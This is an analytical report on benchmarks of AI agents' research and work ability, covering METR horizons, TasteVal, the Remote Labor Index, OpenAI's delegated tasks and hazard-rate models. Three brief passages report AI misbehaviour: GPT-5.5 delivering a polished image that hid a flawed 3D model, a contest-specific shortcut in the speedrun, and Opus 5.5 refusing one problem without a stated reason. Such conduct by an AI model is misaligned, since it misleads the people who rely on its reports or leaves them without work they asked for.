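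The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's speed-up at its horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 | 0.12% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 | 1.32% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 | 1.44% |

The last column is the horizon divided by the cost. If human work costs four times what METR assumed, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes more than four times as long, but the speed-up hardly changes because the agent had almost stopped making progress. The horizon of $14,400 also exceeds the normal budget for a run, so it presumably relies on the agent's curve staying nearly flat.

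The true human cost may well be higher than $2,500. METR's estimate leaves out some 500 hours of thinking and discussion that one contributor reported over the year but couldn't assign to any record. It also leaves out the contributors' computing costs, about $3,000 to $4,000 each for all their records. The agents' spending does include computing, which accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a more efficient scaffold would cut this cost considerably but wouldn't change the horizons dramatically.

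#### What the agents changed

The speedrun's maintainer judged that roughly 70% of the two best agents' ideas were good enough to include. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of the time saved by Opus 4.8 and about 50% of the time saved by GPT-5.5, so the useful gains were closer to 0.9% and 0.5%.

The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's faster method of feeding data to the processors. GPT-5.5 found the opportunity by measuring where each training step lost time. One rejected change stopped updating part of the model once the model was very close to the target. This saved time in the contest but was too specific to that target to be useful elsewhere. The agents spent most of their effort on small adjustments to settings, with GPT-5.5 trying about 650 variants.

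METR chose a recent starting point so that the agents wouldn't already know the later improvements from their training data, as it found they did in runs that started from a much older record. But the recent starting point already included some work by AI, which may have left fewer easy gains for the agents being tested.

None of the six agents used a model from the second half of 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were already available and might do better. In September, METR (2026) used a low-budget version of the speedrun as one of its five tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

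### TasteVal: choosing the right experiments

Programming skill and good research ideas both help in the speedrun. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure only the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. They wrote eight new AI research problems and keep them secret to prevent contamination.

The model being tested acts as the researcher. It reads the problem and sends a written description of an experiment to a programming agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8 in every test. The programming agent carries out the experiment on one GPU and reports the results. The researcher then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

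Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. The experts used the same programming agent and had the same limits, but couldn't use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem.

The main score is the compute multiplier. If a model takes 20 GPU hours to match the score an expert reached after the full 40, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the multiplier is the fraction of the computing budget the expert would have needed to match it. Experts would have needed about 7% of the budget to match the final results of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, so its multiplier is 0.07.

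Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). On a 40-hour budget, this corresponds to matching the expert after about 17 hours. The researchers calculated the multiplier indirectly for the newest models, by comparing them with Claude Opus 5 and then using Opus 5's results against the experts. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one problem, but excluding that problem for everyone hardly changed the result.

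#### Faster progress or better results?

The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The recent rate is close to the 3.6-month doubling time METR found for time horizons. But the quality of the final solutions has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration.

Both trends can be right, because a small advantage in quality can save a lot of computing time. Suppose each doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to a solution's score, and a model is always 0.1 ahead of the expert. If the expert finishes at 1.0, the model finishes at 1.1, which is only 10% better. But the model reached 1.0 in half the GPU time, so its multiplier is 2. The multiplier is useful to a company short of computing power, while the final score is more informative for someone who wants a solution that people couldn't find.

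The problems also gave the researcher fast, reliable feedback. After each experiment, it could see how well its solution did on data similar to the final test. Jaffe and Sherburn removed this feedback and the scoring details from four problems. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, since the experts had received the feedback.

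Experts were still better at judging whether a result reflected more than chance. Training the same model twice can give slightly different scores. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result held.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model examine 540 final solutions for original ideas, and it found no entirely new components. The experts' solutions had none either, so this isn't evidence that people are more inventive. About 72% of the experts' solutions combined published methods, and 20% used a standard recipe. The lack of new components may reflect the limits of a 40-hour test as well as the limits of the models.

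### Research work without a quick score

In METR's November 2026 update, agents had to design evaluations without a quick way to measure their success. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. According to Newsroom America, METR rated designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those by models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Presumably a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still be one that its researchers wouldn't want to use.

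Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had used a similar exercise in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, with conceptual arguments that people had already rated. The agent can't test by experiment whether an argument is good, so it has to rely on its own judgment.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic project, found a similar weakness in judging research plans. It gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another person and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the 60% figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance.

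*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Nobody carried out all the proposals to see which produced better research. A model with unusual but excellent judgment would score badly on *TASTE*, though it would do well on TasteVal if its experiments worked. Any test graded only by human opinion has the same problem, including METR's evaluation-design task.

### Why the results can differ

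Even the tests with a human comparison give people and agents equal amounts of different things:

| Test | Equal for people and agents | Human standard | Feedback during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | No human attempts | Reference solution | A few visible checks |
| RE-Bench | Hours | Experts' scores | Mostly automatic scores |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Money | Estimated cost of past records | Automatic timing |
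| TasteVal | GPU time for experiments | Best expert attempt at each problem | Automatic scores |
| METR's evaluation design | No equal budget | Opinion of METR's staff | No quick score |

On TasteVal, Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78, so it was roughly as efficient as the best expert attempts. But in the NanoGPT speedrun, using the same model cost thousands of dollars and saved little more than a second.

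The starting points probably explain much of the difference. TasteVal's problems were new, and the first submission an agent had to beat was deliberately weak, whereas contributors to NanoGPT had already spent two years removing inefficiencies. An agent that finds ordinary improvements quickly will look excellent on a new problem and much less useful on one where people have already found most of those improvements.

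An Opus 5.5 run on TasteVal cost an average of $282, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. One expert attempt therefore cost as much as about 32 Opus 5.5 runs. Comparing them at equal cost would favour Opus 5.5 more than the equal-computing comparison does, if extra spending still improved its results. The apple-picking model gives a reason to doubt that it would improve them much.

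A comparison at equal computing time is more relevant to a laboratory whose GPUs are fully booked. A comparison at equal hours suits a project with a deadline, although an agent can read and write much faster than a person. METR (2026) observes that if an agent's horizon in human terms were stable across tasks, researchers could use it to predict the agent's performance on a new task. The gap between Opus 4.8's results on TasteVal and NanoGPT is a reason not to assume that the horizon is stable.

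Whether these results apply to ordinary research may depend most on feedback. In the speedrun and TasteVal, an agent can try hundreds of small changes and keep the ones that score best. It can't do this when deciding which problem is worth studying, a decision TasteVal leaves out. Work inside AI companies includes both kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, and it also reports large differences between types of work.

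## Paid freelance projects and research work inside AI companies

AI agents can now finish a substantial share of some kinds of paid work without help. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects on which the best agent had scored 2.5% a year earlier. At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, twice the share in March. OpenAI's rates are far lower than METR's time horizons would suggest for tasks of that length. The writer Ramez Naam estimates the gap at 33-fold, but differences in how people time and describe the tasks could account for much of it.

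### Building the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, a marketplace for remote work. The freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs there and sold the researchers samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The researchers collected 550 projects this way, added some from other sources and kept 240 after several rounds of review.

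Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. In one project, the agent must produce a bathroom floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and realistic images of the room. It gets a scanned plan of the property, photographs and measurements.

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Professional's working time | 11.5 hours | 28.9 hours |
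| Price | $200 | $633 |

The means are much higher because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. Dividing the mean price by the mean time gives about $22 an hour. The professionals reported the times and prices themselves, and the researchers did not adjust old prices for inflation.

Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept each result, and the majority decides. Judging takes about 11 minutes on average. If the professional's version has a minor flaw, the judges overlook similar flaws in the agent's. For the first results, the researchers rechecked every success. They also re-examined a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no acceptable work that the judges had rejected.

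The index counts the professional's version as a success by definition, so it doesn't measure how often a second freelancer, given only the same brief and files, would have satisfied the client.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Of the first six agents, Manus did best, completing six of the 240 projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, completing two. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money ($1,720 of a possible $143,991), because it did not complete the most expensive ones.

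Scores rose slowly, then quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the results from July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest.

| Date | System | Projects completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Leader before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | The Decoder |
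| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | The Decoder |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

Fable 5's score covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the tests were complete. If it had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%. With 240 projects, chance alone makes Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% uncertain by about six percentage points either way, which is much less than its lead over the two models at 21%.

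Better scaffolds may explain part of the rise since 2025. The computer-use scaffold in the first tests had a default limit of one hour per session, and the agents spent an average of only $2.34 per project. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was running models in everyday programming tools such as Claude Code, with the added ability to operate graphical programs. But the model clearly matters too, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests.

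The projects come from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so even 41.3% is not the share of all freelance work that an agent could do. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which would probably be harder for agents. They also left out most content writing because AI could already do much of it. The first exclusion probably raises the score and the second lowers it, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

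### Why the judges rejected projects

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 of the first evaluations into four categories. One piece of work could have several faults.

| Fault | Share of agents' work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | A drawing made of simple shapes, like a child's |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes |
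| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistent files | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

The few successes were mostly in sound, images and text. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos and advertisements, and wrote reports. They also did well on interactive charts, which require only code.

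Many of the failed projects required the agent to look at its own work and notice what was wrong. For example, a program that draws a building can run without errors and still put a wall in the wrong place. Other tests show a similar weakness with visual work. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through a screen than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly.

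By July 2026 the newer models were producing more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The models still made serious mistakes. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the building and delivered it, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was flawed.

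A judge has to open the 3D model to discover this, and AI judges are unreliable at such checks. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that opens both sets of files in real applications and inspects them. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier agents matched the human judges' 3.3%. On newer models, the automatic judge got the ranking right, but its pass rate was about two and a half times the human judges' rate for Opus 4.8 and almost three times for GPT-5.5. An 8.3% score from human judges would have become about 21%, so scores from automatic judges can't be added to the table above.

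### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

Remote Labor Index projects come with a complete brief, and the agent can't ask questions. Inside a company, people give agents whatever they need done that day, often in the middle of a larger project. OpenAI has published success rates for such requests from its own research staff:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
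| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These success rates are for agents working without human help. Agents complete more tasks when someone corrects them along the way. In an earlier analysis of the months up to July, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Both the success rates and the task lengths are estimates. In the September version of the analysis, an AI agent reviewed the researchers' sessions and classified each task as a success or failure when it found evidence of the outcome. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would need, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks. OpenAI revised the method for the November figures, so the September and November results do not form a single series.

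Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes could change the rates considerably. Suppose staff delegate 100 tasks, of which 32 succeed, 38 fail and 30 have unclear outcomes. The reported rate would be 32 out of 70, or 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. OpenAI has not said that the unclear share is this large.

Success also varied widely by type of work. In the table, the figures for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

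| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The same pattern appears in broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. Some types of task may be shorter than others, so these differences don't necessarily show which work is hardest at a given length.

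These differences mean that the overall success rate can change even if the models do not. Suppose staff delegate only monitoring and code for running models, and agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the code. If monitoring makes up 40% of requests, the overall rate is 0.4 × 79 + 0.6 × 25 = 46.6%. If monitoring's share rises to 60%, the overall rate is 57.4%, nearly 11 points higher.

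The mix of tasks changed during 2026. Use of agents grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring, where success rates are high. That would raise the overall rate. But OpenAI also found that staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Among tasks of similar length, such as two to four hours, researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder problems, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the progress. OpenAI warns that the mix may have affected its figures, but the published rates don't show by how much.

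An agent that succeeds less than half the time can still be useful to someone who runs several at once and discards the failures. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at the same time. The median researcher's agent use would cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months.

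The savings depend on how easily people can find the failures. TechRadar reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. OpenAI's specialists said people had supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that popular charts of AI progress greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and at about nine minutes for work inside Google, which published a similar chart for a single period.

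The horizons that Naam extrapolates from METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes and 41 times as long as Google's. They therefore come to almost nine hours for OpenAI (16 × 33 = 528 minutes) and just over six hours for Google.

OpenAI's two published rates for October allow a rough check of the 16 minutes with METR's formula. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups. The odds are 0.46/0.54 = 0.852 for the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65 = 0.538 for the longer ones. The steepness of the curve is then

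$$\beta = \frac{\log(0.852/0.538)}{\log 2} \approx 0.66,$$

and the two horizons are

$$h_{50} = 2.83 \times 0.852^{1/0.66} \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}, \qquad h_{80} = h_{50} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/0.66} \approx 16 \text{ minutes}.$$

This matches Naam's figure, although it includes no adjustment and extrapolates the curve from tasks of at least two hours down to 15 minutes. The match supports the rough size of the estimate, but not its precision.

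Part of the 33-fold gap depends on an extrapolation. Naam estimates the nine-hour 80% horizon, which METR has not measured, by extending METR's trend to newer models through their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The longest measured horizon in Naam's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The true gap is probably larger than 15-fold, since OpenAI's October data come from a later period and probably newer models, but the increase from 15-fold to 33-fold depends on the extrapolation.

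### Impossible requests

Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. These problems matter especially at the 80% level, because if one request in five were impossible, even a perfect model could succeed at no more than 80% of tasks of any length.

The next table repeats the rough calculation after removing different shares of impossible tasks from both groups. For example, if 10% of tasks are impossible, a success rate of 46% on all tasks becomes 46/0.9 = 51% on the possible ones.

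| Assumed share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 2.3 times |

The adjustment can't close the gap on its own. Even if 20% of tasks were impossible, the extrapolated nine hours would be 12 times as long as the October horizon. But the size of the adjustment matters much more than Naam suggests by writing that none of the overall conclusions change much.

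The number of impossible tasks staff delegated matters most for Naam's second claim, that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has grown far more slowly than forecasts predicted. Naam bases this claim on the months from June to October. In the rough calculation for March to October, the 80% horizon grows by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3, depending on that number. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to impossible tasks. Without any adjustment, it rises from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, a factor of 2.6. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give a factor of 3.9 over the same seven months. Progress inside OpenAI therefore looks slower than on METR's tests, but not dramatically slower at the 50% level.

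### Whose hours, and which tasks?

The strongest reply to Naam is that METR measures task length by how long newcomers take, and on METR's own code newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are of how long its own staff would take, adjusting by the same ratios would reduce the 33-fold gap to a factor of two to seven. The 41-fold gap at Google would fall to a factor of two to eight.

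Naam accepts that experts are faster but considers a tenfold difference too small to explain the results. That difference would still explain most of the gap, leaving a factor of about three at OpenAI and four at Google. A more serious weakness in the reply is that OpenAI's September report describes task length only as the time "a human" would take. If the estimates assume a capable outsider, they need no correction for experts' speed. The ratios also may not hold for AI research.

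Delegated tasks are also vaguer than METR's, which newcomers can do from the instructions alone. A researcher instructing an agent may leave out background that any colleague would know, or may not have decided yet what the result should look like. The resulting failures matter to anyone delegating work because they waste time, but they are weaker evidence that the model lacks skill, since a clearer request might have succeeded.

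METR's tests partly support Naam. In METR's November 2026 update, results on the more expensive tasks of a given length were closer to OpenAI's figures. Some of the difference between METR's tests and OpenAI's work may therefore come from the kinds of task rather than from how people measured their length.

However, price is not a reliable measure of difficulty. METR's January note mentions an earlier OpenAI result on SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, in which a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it. Better-paid jobs should generally take longer, and the note's author could not explain the result.

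METR also says that it mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might be able to do within one or two years. Its tasks should therefore be harder for AI than ordinary work of the same length, which should make horizons on its tests shorter. Those horizons are still much longer than Naam's estimates for OpenAI and Google, which suggests that unclear instructions, missing background and faster staff have a large combined effect.

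Evidence from another workplace also supports Naam's main point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure Naam used to extend METR's horizons to newer models.

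## Why success falls with length and varies between similar tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake, so success would fall with length even if every step were equally hard. This explains only part of the decline in agents' scores. Agents often pass one task every time and fail another of the same length every time. They also do worse at later steps when they have to build on their own earlier work instead of a correct version of it. In failed runs, the decisive error often comes early, and the agent then overlooks evidence that something is wrong.

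### When every step must succeed

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps, if its mistakes are independent and a single one ruins the attempt. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

| Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

If every step carries the same independent risk of an error that ruins the task, an agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At a 0.1% error rate, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate, so an improvement that is barely visible on short tasks can greatly extend its time horizon.

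Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. Some steps are much harder than others, and an agent can recover from a mistake, for example by running a test, seeing it fail and repairing its code.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, with human working time in place of steps. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, assumed a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, given that none has happened so far. If its value is $\lambda$, the success rate $S$ falls with task length $t$ as

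$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\lambda S, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The 50% time horizon $h$ is the length at which $S = 1/2$. This gives $\lambda = \ln 2 / h$, and therefore

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The time horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

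The model needs only one number per agent, so it makes a prediction that METR's results can contradict. Setting $S = 0.8$ gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h\,\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322\,h.$$

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise. The constant-hazard model also explained why the 50% and 80% horizons had grown at the same pace, since halving the hazard rate doubles both.

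Claude Opus 4.6 fits much less well. Its 12-hour horizon implies an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours, but METR's fitted curve gives about 70 minutes. The gap is smaller in two of METR's alternative analyses:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant hazard | 80% horizon, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | About 1 h 10 min |
| Same curve steepness for every model | 8 h 20 min | 2 h 41 min | About 1 h 35 min |
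| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h | 2 h 54 min | Over 2 h |

The last row suggests that much of the mismatch comes from failures on very short tasks. Small risks adding up over hours of work can't explain those.

Human success rates fit a constant hazard even less well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would put their success rate at 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, but it was still above 20% at twelve hours. (Ord gives 6.25% for twelve hours, which is the value for six.)

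### Does the risk fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, and adds a second number, $\kappa$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

At $\kappa = 1$ the hazard is constant. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI models make random errors throughout.

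Ord accepted in February 2026 that the hazard probably declines. The table shows how much this matters for an agent with a 12-hour horizon:

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) | METR's curve for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 93% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 70% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 30% |

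The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. When METR (2026) tested the curves on tasks left out of the fit, they predicted the results about equally well. But they give very different estimates for highly reliable work. According to Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, at a twentieth of the logistic estimate.

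Each point on either curve is an average over different tasks, so neither curve shows what happens within a single task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard, with a half-life of ten hours, on 80% of the tasks in a suite and can't do the other 20% at any length. Its average success is 80% on the shortest tasks, 75% at one hour, 40% at ten hours and 20% at twenty. On a chart, the hazard seems to fall with length, because a fifth of the attempts seem to fail immediately and the rest seem fairly safe, but it doesn't fall on any individual task. Mixing easy and hard tasks has a similar effect, because most of the successes at long lengths come from the easy ones.

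*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce METR's curve exactly, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. Measuring the curve more precisely would therefore not show whether hazards within tasks are constant or rising.

An agent's four-run horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs. In Zhao's model, this is a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon if the hazard is constant, however much tasks differ in difficulty, and about a tenth if the hazard falls with κ = 0.6. In an analysis of METR's runs that Zhao cites, the ordinary horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times the four-run horizon, so agents repeat their successes more often than the model predicts with either hazard.

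Zhao's own estimates reject a constant or falling average hazard (the risk of failure at each point in a task) for five leading models on METR's 2025 suite, but only under assumptions that researchers can't check with the data. On the 2026 suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The risk may rise during a task, or human time may be such a loose measure of difficulty that an agent finds some two-hour tasks easy and others impossible. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

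### Always, never and sometimes

GPT-5's success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If it passes half of its attempts at the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%, the same as for a coin flip. Six heads in a row have a probability of (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. For a task picked at random from GPT-5's three groups, the probability of six successes in a row is

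$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 0 + \tfrac13 \times \left(\tfrac12\right)^6 \approx 34\%.$$

The chance of at least one success in six attempts is only 66%, compared with 98% for independent coin flips. Each result also carries information about the next attempt at the same task:

| Results so far | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | If attempts were coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
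| One failure | 17% | 50% |
| Two failures | 10% | 50% |
| One success | 83% | 50% |
| Two successes | 90% | 50% |

After an agent fails a task twice, changing the instructions or supplying missing information usually works better than running it a third time. A user can trust the agent more than its average score would justify when it has already succeeded several times on the exact task.

That trust is less justified for similar tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on several versions of each type of business task. One agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 78.7% of the time but handled all ten versions of only 40.6% of the task types. If success on each version were independent, that figure would be 9%, so the agent was clearly reliable on some types. But if a company automated a whole type after seeing the agent succeed on one version, the agent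 would fail at least one of the other nine about half the time (1 − 40.6/78.7 = 48%).

The three groups also appear in other tests, in different proportions. *GameLogicBench* (2026) has programming tasks from video games, and *Bank-World* (2026) has 25 banking tasks.

| Test | Model | Attempts per task | Always solved | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, tasks of 1.5–3 hours | GPT-5 | 6–8 | About a third | About a third | About a third |
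| GameLogicBench | Qwen-3.8-Max | 3 | 27.8% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| Bank-World | Sol | 8 | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| Bank-World | Gemini | 8 | 0% | 76% | 24% |

Consistency depends on the model as well as the task. On Bank-World, Sol solved 20 tasks at least once and Gemini 19, but Sol solved eight of them every time, while Gemini solved none every time. On *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test built from scientific software, Gemini had both successes and failures over three attempts on 33 of 85 tasks, compared with only eight for Astra.

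The reliability of the labels "always" and "never" depends on the number of attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will pass six times in a row 53% of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives the reverse case, in which a task that an agent solves one time in ten stays unsolved through eight attempts 43% of the time. In its experiments, a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Two modified versions then solved seven of these at least once, but the paper does not attribute those successes to the modifications, since chance alone could produce a few.

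Some of the variation comes from features that don't affect how long a task takes a human, such as a hidden test that requires a particular function name. In some fields, human time hardly predicts success. METR excludes a benchmark from its main comparison of time horizons if doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. On METR's own suite, the factor for Opus 4.6 is about 1.5.

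### More work or harder work?

Agents may fail more often on longer tasks because there are more steps, because the steps are harder, or because the agents' own earlier work has made them harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling success rate can't distinguish between these causes. For example, making a hundred independent renamings in a program gets no harder from first to last, whereas a mistake in the first of four stages of moving the program to a new database can spoil the other three.

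In July 2026 they proposed a measure called the horizon residual. A tester divides the task into stages and starts the agent at each one from a correct checkpoint, with all earlier stages complete. Multiplying the success rates of the stages predicts how often the agent should complete the whole task. The residual compares this prediction with success in full, uninterrupted runs:

$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}.$$

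For five stages with a 90% success rate each, the predicted success rate for a full run is 0.9^5, or 59%. If the agent completes only 40% of its full runs, the residual is ln(0.59/0.40) ≈ 0.39. The predicted rate is about 1.5 times the actual one, so compounding alone doesn't explain the agent's failures. A residual near zero would mean compounding was enough to explain them. A negative residual would mean the agent did better in full runs than predicted, perhaps because what it learned in one stage helped in the next.

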